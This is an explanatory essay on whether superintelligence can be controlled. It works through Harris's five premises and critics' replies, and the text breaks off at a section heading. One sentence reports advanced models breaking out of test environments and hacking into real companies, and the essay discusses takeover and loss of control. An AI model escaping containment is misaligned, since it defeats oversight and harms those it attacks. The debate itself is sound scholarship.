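# Can superintelligence be controlled if no method of constraint is known?

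## The question and the argument behind it

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence acts as its makers or humanity intend. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, but mathematicians and philosophers have worried about controlling one since the middle of the twentieth century. The best-known popular statement of the worry is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk by the American neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris. Harris argued that machines will keep improving until they surpass people, and that even a slight mismatch between their goals and human ones could then destroy humanity. He offered no solution beyond asking more people to think about the problem. The lack of a known solution does not show that control is impossible.

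### The terms

A chess program on an ordinary phone beats every living grandmaster. A superintelligence would outperform people just as decisively at law, medicine, engineering, persuasion and almost everything else that takes thought. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* uses a similar definition from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems.

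Writers differ on how much smarter than people a machine must be to count as superintelligent. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a system smarter than all eight billion humans together would certainly count. Harris sets a much lower bar with the example of a machine that is no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but runs a million times faster, and so would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The difference matters for control because a supervisor with enough time could probably follow the reasoning of Harris's machine step by step, but perhaps no amount of time would be enough to follow a machine whose thinking was deeper as well as faster.

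Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. A new employee who can do the accounts, draft a letter of complaint and learn the booking system has this kind of range, unlike a satnav, which only finds routes. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, described general intelligence as the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts. He doubted that a machine with that ability would ever be only as capable as humans, because ordinary computers already exceed people in memory and calculation. On his view, AGI and superintelligence arrive more or less together. The two terms are still worth distinguishing, because someone can expect human-level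 machines but doubt that far more capable ones will exist.

The control problem can be compared to hiring an electrician to rewire a house when the client cannot judge the wiring. The client can still rely on references, building inspectors and the courts, because other people understand wiring as well as the electrician does. No human inspector would understand a superintelligence's work as well as the superintelligence did. In the same 2015 essay, Harris wrote that a solution would "guarantee obedience in any advanced AGI", which is a very high bar. Electricians offer no such guarantee, and a good part of the dispute over whether control is possible is about whether anything less would be enough.

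A constraint is anything that limits what a system can do or what it tries to do. A dog's lead is a constraint, and so is the training that has taught it not to bite. Alignment is agreement between what a system tries to do and what the people concerned want. A dog with no wish to chase the neighbour's hens is aligned with the neighbour on that point. Containment means preventing a system from affecting the world in harmful ways, whatever it is trying to do. A high enough fence keeps the hens safe even from a dog that wants to eat them.

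Containment sometimes fails even with present systems. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of advanced models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. Alignment may not be enough for control either, because an aligned system much more powerful than people could still make decisions for them. OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

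### Before Harris

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after they appeared, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they must be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine", which CBS News quotes him as defining as one that can surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough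 to tell them how to keep it under control. *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was the first widely read book on the subject. It divides the possible constraints into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do.

### The argument in five premises

Most parts of the argument, then, were in print before Harris spoke. He combined them in a talk of about fifteen minutes, saying that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible or inevitable must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, lists the same three. These assumptions support only the claim that superintelligence will arrive, and Harris makes the two claims about control and danger elsewhere in the talk. The full argument is as follows.

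1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence or anywhere near it.

So superintelligence will come.

4. Nobody knows an adequate way to constrain a superintelligence.
5. A small divergence between its goals and human goals could be disastrous.

Harris supports premise 1 with the human brain, which is made of atoms and can think. For premise 2 he appeals to the value of intelligence. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to understand economies and the climate, and he thinks that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could stop them from building machines that help. He calls premise 3 the crucial insight. He asks the audience to picture a scale of intelligence with a chicken low down and John von Neumann, by reputation one of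 the cleverest people who ever lived, near the top of the human range, and he sees no reason why the scale should end there. He presents premise 4 as a question, asking how anyone could understand, "much less constrain", a mind that does millennia of work in a week. He illustrates premise 5 with ants. People do not hate ants and sometimes step around them, but they destroy a nest without a thought when they want to build on the site.

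### Which conclusion needs which premises

The conclusion that superintelligence will arrive depends on all of premises 1 to 3. If intelligence were more than information processing, better computers might never acquire it. If people stopped improving their machines, the machines would stay as they are. If humans were already near the upper limit of intelligence, machines might match them and then improve little further.

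The argument has a gap even if all three premises hold. Harris says that the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress is enough to get there eventually. This is mathematically false, since a runner who covers half of the remaining distance every minute makes progress forever but never reaches the line. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that improvement will not plateau below the level in question, which is a stronger claim than "we just need to keep going".

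The conclusion that a superintelligence will arrive with nobody able to control it depends on premise 4 and on an assumption Harris does not list, that nobody will find a method in time. Premise 4 describes the current state of research, which can change.

The conclusion that disaster will follow also needs premise 5, which is only about what could happen. In *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, TED's shortened text of his talk, Harris (2016) finds it very difficult to see how these gains won't destroy humanity or inspire it to destroy itself. MIRI researchers go further and forecast an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The premises don't establish that disaster will happen, so anyone who claims it will has to show that a harmful divergence is likely and that it would go uncorrected.

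Harris also draws a conclusion that does not depend on premises 4 and 5. Even if the first superintelligence behaves exactly as its makers intend, he expects mass unemployment and extreme inequality. He also fears that a mere rumour of the machine could push rival states towards war, since whoever is six months ahead would be 500,000 years ahead in machine-time. These fears rest on premises 1 to 3 and some claims about economics and international politics, so a complete solution to the control problem would not resolve them.

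His practical recommendation is a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make such systems safe and avoid an arms race. Accepting it requires less confidence in the five premises than accepting his other conclusions does. For illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). That is a very good reason to fund research, though a poor basis for announcing the end of the world. To show that the research is pointless, a critic has to do more than cast doubt on one premise.

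### Where the critics disagree

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 1. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that human mathematical understanding draws on physical processes that no computer can carry out. If he is right, faster computers and better programs will never produce general intelligence.

Opposition to premise 2 has been more political than philosophical. Harris saw "no brake to pull", but Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) treats the matter as one governments can decide. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes that superintelligence is arriving but has also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its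 most capable models that September, and that this hurt its competitive position. The pause shows that developers have some ability to stop, but a temporary pause at one company falls far short of the permanent, worldwide halt that would make premise 2 false. Harris was predicting that development won't stop, whereas Miotti is demanding that it stop, so a pessimist could accept both positions.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, disputed premise 3 in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the chicken, von Neumann and the machine can't be placed on a single scale, and that nobody has evidence that any of these dimensions extends without limit. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task is a superintelligence whether or not a single scale exists.

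Premise 4 has an unusual mix of supporters. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the field is trying to build superintelligent AI and does not know how to do so safely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagree in their 2023 essay, "AI Is Easy to Control". They argue that developers can inspect and alter every number inside a neural network and correct its behaviour as often as they like, which is more power than anyone has over an employee or a child. That is true of present systems, but it is much less clear how much of this advantage developers would keep over a system that understood its own training better than they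 do.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent person to reject premise 5. According to TVW, he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and fears instead that a few owners will control the AI through which everyone gets information. LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Harris could accept this, since the builders in the ant example have no wish to dominate ants. Their remaining disagreement is about how likely a serious clash of goals is and whether people could correct it.

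Some critics do not challenge any of the five premises. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot interprets the warnings as a new form of very old anxieties about the end of the world and considers them of limited interest for policy. This may explain why the warnings hold people's attention, but the premises could still be sound. Other critics dispute the timing. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects comprehensive human-level skill to take years, if not decades. Both could be right without undermining the argument, because none of its premises includes a date. This is roughly why Harris calls it a non sequitur to dismiss the risk as far off.

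### AI systems in late 2026

Superintelligent machines are less hypothetical than they were in 2016. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a finding by the testing nonprofit METR that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the finding.

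Progress is also uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks an AI system can finish, and that the gap is growing.

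## Is intelligence information processing?

Harris's first premise, that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, can mean at least three things. The first is that what happens in someone's brain when they plan a holiday is information processing. The second is that the right processing, in a brain or anything else, is enough to produce the behaviour of intelligent people. The third and most ambitious is that the right processing is also enough to produce a conscious mind, one that understands and feels.

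The argument for superintelligence depends only on the claim about behaviour. A system is superintelligent because of how well it performs, and a machine that designs a better vaccine than virologists can has outperformed them whether or not it felt anything. Harris fears machines that could treat people like ants "whether they're conscious or not". The claim about brains supports his case but isn't essential to it. A pocket calculator multiplies without using any of the methods people use, and machines might achieve other human results by equally unfamiliar methods.

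The term "information processing" in the premise is too loose. It could cover anything a brain does with sensory input, including processes that no computer can copy. Penrose, who believes that brains rely on such processes, could accept the premise as Harris words it. Harris's conclusion is about computers, so the premise has to mean that processing that computers can carry out is enough for every sort of intelligent behaviour.

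### The case for the premise

Harris starts from existing machines, many of which perform a narrow task at a superhuman level. This shows that computation is enough for some tasks, but the critics mostly dispute the generalization to all tasks, which these machines don't establish.

Harris's appeal to the brain helps fill the gap, since whatever a physical object does must follow from physical processes. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland set out the next step in *Scientific American* (1990). A person's responses to the world are, mathematically, a function from inputs to outputs. Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s implies that a suitable symbol-manipulating machine can compute any function for which a step-by-step procedure exists. The Churchlands wrote that the function behind human behaviour was "presumably" of this kind, an assumption Penrose disputes.

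A more concrete version of the argument involves copying a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Nobody is close to doing this for a human being. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that scientists had mapped all the connections among the 302 neurons of a small roundworm and still could not model its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. But the argument only requires that the copy be possible in principle. If it is, intelligent behaviour doesn't require anything that computers lack, and engineers could look for a more efficient way of producing it.

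The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker fully accepts the premise but disputes other parts of Harris's argument. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that correspond to states of the world, and reasoning as physical operations on those patterns. He thinks working AI systems confirm that information processing is enough to explain intelligence. But he considers the fear of an AI takeover fanciful, mainly because being smart is not the same as wanting something. He also calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge specific to one kind of problem, and doubts that faster processing could turn the gadgets into an all-purpose problem solver.

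Part of Pinker's essay is out of date. In a 2019 collection, he wrote that AI succeeded only on problems that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked in ordinary language throughout and kept to the contest's time limit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

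### Searle and the Chinese room

The best-known objection to the idea that computers can think comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who first published it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to hand other symbols back. In the version he wrote for *Scientific American* (1990), the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

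Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. Philosophers have argued over this exchange for more than forty years, but Harris's argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because Searle grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a program can behave like a fluent speaker. He disputes the claim that it would understand what it says.

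John Searle made a more radical argument than his Chinese room when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014. He wrote that when a person adds 2 and 2, the computation is real whatever anyone else thinks about it, whereas a pocket calculator doing the same sum undergoes only electrical changes, which count as computation because people interpret them that way. Preston notes that Searle concedes less here than in the Chinese room argument, which accepts that the computer computes. In the review, a machine computes only relative to an observer, so it could hardly owe its intelligence to information processing.

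The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, replied in *The New York Review of Books* that information depends on both the message and the receiver. He compared it to food, which depends on who is eating, although sand is never food. Likewise, people may decide what a calculator's display means, but they can't make a broken calculator add correctly by interpreting it differently.

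Even if Searle is right about computation, Harris can restate the premise without using the word. Searle accepts that the electrical changes are real and independent of any observer. Those changes move the aircraft's rudder or send the bank transfer. Harris only needs to claim that some sequence of such changes would produce superhuman performance. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) argues similarly that nobody would care about the label if the machine were already debating the question with us.

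Searle's comparison with an artificial heart is harder to answer. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, and he thought that a computer model of a brain would produce no consciousness. To be conscious, he argued, an artificial brain would have to duplicate the causal powers of a real one, perhaps in some other material. This may well be true of consciousness. It is much less plausible for skill, because the products of intellectual work are themselves information. If a simulated mathematician writes down a valid proof, the proof is as valid as one written by a person.

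Searle more or less agreed. He allowed that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess, in a passage quoted in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014). He thought consciousness mattered only to the fear of a malicious machine, since malice without consciousness would not be real. Harris doesn't predict malice. Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied to Searle that the danger lies in what a machine does, and that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without supposing they were conscious.

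The AI results of 2025 and 2026 don't refute Searle's view of understanding, since no test score could, but they do make it less reassuring. Floridi thinks that digital systems understand nothing and are no cleverer than a toaster, yet he says they outperform people in a growing number of tasks.

### Landgrebe and Smith: minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons (Landgrebe and Smith 2025, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, second edition). In a chapter against Harris, *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they also deny that a computer could emulate the intelligence of even a crow or a rabbit. They are strict materialists and don't appeal to a soul, but they think that some material systems can't be modelled mathematically.

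They start from the fact that a computer can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. The solar system and a toaster are easy to model because fixed laws describe them well. They class human beings, like the weather and the stock market, as complex systems. Such a system takes in energy, responds to its surroundings and keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, as a language does when someone coins a word. They hold that nobody can model more than fragments of such a system. Since human intelligence comes from one, they conclude that no computer will reproduce it.

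The technical core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average across all cases at one time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a process that lacks this property. In each round of a gamble, a player's money grows by half or shrinks by 40 per cent, with equal chances. If many people play one round with £100 each, the average result is £105. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from £100 to £150 to £90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Over many rounds, the average across players keeps growing, but almost every player loses nearly all their money.

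They connect this to how AI systems learn. Training adjusts a system *f* to reduce its average error on *n* past examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far each answer is from the right one. A low error on past examples is a good guide to future performance if the future cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps generating situations unlike those in any training set, so a low error on past examples is no longer a reliable guide.

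The guarantee does lapse, but people have no such guarantee either. A doctor who trained before 2020 saw no cases of Covid in training, and a machine only has to cope with the unfamiliar better than that doctor does. A lack of ergodicity also can't be what makes a system impossible to model, because the gamble is non-ergodic and anyone with a calculator can work out what happens in it. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then some other property of those systems must make them impossible to model.

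The weakest step is the assumption that a machine must model the human system to match what it does. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that computers can only partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The comparison is awkward for them because computer forecasts are far better than anything a person could produce by looking at the sky. In the chapter on Harris, they also accept that machine translation works, because its inventors approximated a subset of the outputs of human language closely enough to be useful. They don't show how large such a subset can become. If it grew to cover nearly all cognitive tasks, the result would be a superintelligence that did not model the human system.

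Their answer to the brain-copying argument has a similar weakness. They concede that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once known, but object that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build an exact copy. But a copy with slightly wrong starting conditions might be just as clever as the original, even though its thoughts would soon differ. They add that even an exact copy would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, but this is also true of every human being.

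It is also unclear whether the barrier is meant to be permanent. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten quotes the first edition's claim that no solution can be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics". But in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That requirement might make superintelligence very unlikely, but it would not make it impossible.

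*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody, "proves" that no machine will ever be larger than a person. One of its arguments is that scientists don't fully understand how the human body grows, and so can't build anything larger. The parody shows that engineers may be able to outdo nature at something without understanding how nature does it, but not that they will succeed with intelligence.

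Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise the evidence that AI is becoming generally capable. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, so a high score on a public test may reflect memory as much as skill. Stanford HAI reports flaws in other tests too, including a mathematics test in which 42 per cent of the questions were invalid.

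The olympiad result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the contest uses new problems each year. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that new olympiad problems resemble old ones and that real life is less orderly. Some of the 2026 evidence fits that view. METR, for example, found that models asked to design new tests of AI ability produced nothing useful. The recent results therefore don't refute Landgrebe and Smith outright, but they do show that machines can match a large and growing part of human performance, which is difficult to explain if the barrier is where Landgrebe and Smith put it.

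The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the argument may prove something less comforting than intended. People often build things they don't fully understand. If a system can be both intelligent and too complex to model, engineers might build it and then find that nobody can formally guarantee its safety.

### Is there a single scale?

Kevin Kelly raises a different objection, that intelligence has no single scale, which implies that "smarter than humans" means nothing. One of his examples in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* is the squirrel, which can remember where it buried several thousand acorns. No person could do that, but nobody thinks squirrels are cleverer than people. Kelly accepts that a computer could emulate human thinking with unlimited time and memory, but he expects real machines to think in alien ways and to be better than people at some things and worse at others.

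Current AI systems look a lot like this. The year that Gemini Deep Think won its gold medal, the best AI model on a test called ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people, according to United Nations University. The two results may have come from different models, but we can imagine one system that achieved both and compare it with an adult who can't solve any maths olympiad problems.

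The machine gets 83 per cent in mathematics (35 out of 42) and 50 per cent on clocks, while the adult gets 0 and 90. If the two tasks count equally, the machine wins by about 67 to 45, but if clocks count for three-quarters of the total, the adult wins by about 68 to 58. The scores don't determine the right weights, so Kelly is correct that there may be no fact about which is more intelligent.

The comparison can still make sense in some cases. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on a Princeton University blog, gives the example of playing centre field in baseball. The position takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, but every major-league player is better than the blog's author at all of them, so no choice of weights could make him the better centre fielder. A reader objected in the comments that the skills of a centre fielder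 are much better understood than the components of intelligence. This is true, but we can see who did a task better without a theory of intelligence.

The definition of superintelligence covers only "nearly all" cognitive tasks, so a machine could be very bad with clocks and still qualify. The phrase is somewhat vague, because there is no official list of tasks and people can divide them up differently, but many useful terms are equally vague. The machine in the example falls far short of the definition, because two tasks are not nearly all of them and it is bad at one of the two.

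Kelly's better argument is that no engineering design can be the best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does physically. The trade-off is real, but it mainly limits how well a general machine would do against specialised ones. A general system could lose to a chess program at chess and to a translation program at translation, and still beat every human at both. It could also use the chess program to play chess. Whether a single system will ever outperform people so widely is an open question.

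How hard a machine is to control depends less on its total score than on which tasks it is good at. A system that was superhuman at finding software flaws and persuading people could be very hard to restrain even if it failed at simple tasks such as telling the time. If Kelly is right, there is still some hope of control, because a machine with uneven abilities has weaknesses that people could exploit, at least until someone fixes them.

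## Would machines go far beyond human intelligence?

Even if computation is enough for intelligence and machines one day match people at everything, Harris's conclusion would fail if progress stopped there. Progress might stop because nothing much smarter than a person can exist, which would make premise 3 false, or because people could not keep finding improvements, which would make premise 2 false. Harris thinks both are unlikely, and he adds that machines smarter than their makers will begin to improve themselves.

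### Is there room above the human level?

In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that he knows of no principle that would stop an AI from being more intelligent than any living person, and that no law of nature makes humans as intelligent as they could be. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither limit. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists other advantages that Bostrom sees in software, such as being easy to copy, edit and give more memory. It takes decades to raise and train one good engineer, but a company with an equally good program could start a thousand copies in an afternoon if it had the chips.

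In a remark that Brundage quotes, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought that AI might one day hit a wall that human intelligence faces too, because some problems become exponentially more complex as they grow. This could explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. As an example of exponential growth, there are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no choices, so each extra choice doubles the work of testing them all. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

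Good thinkers mostly avoid this kind of brute-force search, and nobody knows the limits of what better shortcuts could achieve. The number of possible chess games also grows exponentially with their length, yet programs play far better than any human, so human ability at chess was nowhere near the limit. It would be odd if humans were at the limit in nearly everything else, though that is only a guess. Bengio himself has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about superintelligence.

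### Good's intelligence explosion

Intelligence can exceed the human level, but that doesn't guarantee that machines ever will. Good argued in 1965 that they would, by designing their own successors. His ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. Since people had built it, it should be able to build something better still, and its successor could do the same.

This is fairly convincing for one generation. But Good said that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and it might not, because each improvement could be smaller than the last.

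In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap by explicitly assuming that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After a hundred generations, the latest machine would be nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original designer (1.1¹⁰⁰), though it is unclear what that would mean. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

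Chalmers's argument works for any ability that helps to improve itself, provided that other abilities grow along with it, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It does need a method of making AI that people or machines can keep improving. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but no refinement of that method obviously leads to ever cleverer children, so software looks more promising.

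In support of proportionality, Chalmers observed that the difference between Turing and an average person was enough to determine whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage can matter enormously at the right moment. But Turing worked when the easy ideas in computing were still available, so his success is weak evidence about whether a hundredth generation of machines could take the next step as easily as the first generation did.

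### Returns to intelligence

A simple equation shows how much depends on this. Let I be a machine's intelligence and t be time, and suppose that the machine improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵏ

starting from I = 1. The exponent k stands for the returns to intelligence. When I doubles, the speed of improvement quadruples if k = 2, doubles if k = 1 and rises by only about 41 per cent if k = 0.5. The table gives the time that I takes to reach various levels.

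| k | Solution | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 0.69 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 18 | 198 |

With k = 2, intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Real intelligence can't be infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, but growth would be explosive until something else limited it. With k = 1, growth is exponential, which matches Chalmers's assumption if every generation takes equally long. With k = 0.5, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but intelligence still rises without limit. The equation doesn't specify the unit of time, which could be a month or a century.

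The three cases look much alike at first, since the first doubling takes between 0.50 and 0.83 units of time in each. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to which case we are in. None of them levels off. Diminishing returns alone can't hold machines at the human level forever, though they can make the wait very long. With k = −9, for example, the first doubling takes about 102 units of time.

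Brundage reports Bostrom's version of the same idea, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of making further gains ("recalcitrance"). If effort grows in proportion to I, then difficulty stays constant when k = 1 and grows with the square root of I when k = 0.5. For k to be 2, improvement would have to get easier as machines got smarter, which seems unlikely if designers find the easiest improvements first.

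### A mind a million times faster

In one example, Harris assumes that a machine mind would work a million times faster than a human one, because electronic circuits are that much faster than biochemical ones. He calculates that it would get through 20,000 years of human thought in a week. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, so his figure is a fair rounding.

In *It's not Intelligence*, published on Conscious Entities in 2016, Peter Hankins argued that fast circuits need not produce fast thinking. He noted that computers had become vastly more powerful over twenty years, yet people using them for word processing and spreadsheets still had to wait for them to finish. He thought neurons might already be close to a natural optimum, and challenged engineers to build a robot that runs a million times faster than a cheetah.

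The cheetah comparison is unfair because running is limited by the need to push against the ground, a limit that doesn't apply to thinking. But Hankins is right that Harris can't infer how fast a machine would think from how fast its circuits run. If a machine needed a million circuit operations to do the work of one operation in a neuron, its speed advantage would disappear. Language models already write much faster than people, but not close to a million times faster.

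Even a mind that did think a million times faster would not make 19,000 years of progress in a week. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest of the job comes to take up nearly all the time. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that 90 per cent of research is thinking, which the machine does a million times faster, and that the other 10 per cent is waiting for cells to grow or for patients in a trial to recover. The total gain is just under tenfold, so the machine's week yields about ten weeks of progress. If waiting takes up only 1 per cent of research, the gain is about a hundredfold, or nearly two years of progress in a week.

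The share of time spent waiting for experiments could shrink, because a machine with centuries to think between experiments could choose them better and skip some. Some projects also involve very little waiting. Anyone looking for flaws in software needs only the software and time to think. Amdahl's law is therefore more reassuring about new drugs and weapons than about hacking. A supervisor might manage to review ten weeks of results in a week, but could never check the 19,000 years of thought behind them.

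Hankins also doubted that more intelligence would speed up invention much, because inventions have to come in a certain order. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in antiquity, but he couldn't develop it further because nobody could make strong enough boilers. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after learning about earlier theories of evolution, studying tropical wildlife and reading Malthus. Hankins found it plausible that humans are already original enough for progress to go roughly as fast as it can, which would mean that k in the equation is about zero.

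Darwin is a doubtful example for him, though, because a quicker mind might have made the discovery decades sooner. Malthus published his essay in 1798, and forty years passed before Darwin read it and saw what it implied about species.

### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on bodies, education, tools and books as well as brains, and that civilization as a whole solves most of the hard problems. A gifted child who grew up alone in the wild, for example, would not invent calculus. He concluded that improving the "brain" of one AI would achieve little, because its surroundings would limit it. He also argued that science already improves itself by producing the instruments and computers that scientists use, yet makes roughly steady progress while consuming exponentially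 more resources.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage cites, had a related doubt. He regards intelligence as a collection of many good mental tools, with no one place to improve it, and he couldn't see how a single project would improve its AI vastly faster than the rest of the world improved theirs.

Surroundings can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn calculus. AI systems also already have a civilization to draw on, because they learn from human writing, use human software and can work together in large numbers. Hanson doubts that one project would get far ahead of the others, but the world's AI systems could still get far ahead of people together. Chollet's comparison with science is a stronger objection to Good, but scientists' brains have stayed much the same throughout, so the history of science is a poor test of what happens when research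 improves the researchers.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more detailed case in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), which rejects the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That would require very fast growth over a long period, and he thinks that Chalmers and Bostrom offer far too little evidence for it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Growth can also run into a bottleneck or exhaust some resource. Performance often rises much more slowly than the resources used, as in chess and weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing power has produced only steady gains.

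The chip figures also show that progress can stay fast despite diminishing returns, since density kept doubling as the industry hired more researchers. The number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. It is uncertain whether their numbers and skill would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and Thorstad is right that nobody should simply assume it. But his argument is about an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence could still arrive over generations, without ever becoming thousands of times more intelligent than its makers.

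### How much AI contributes to AI research

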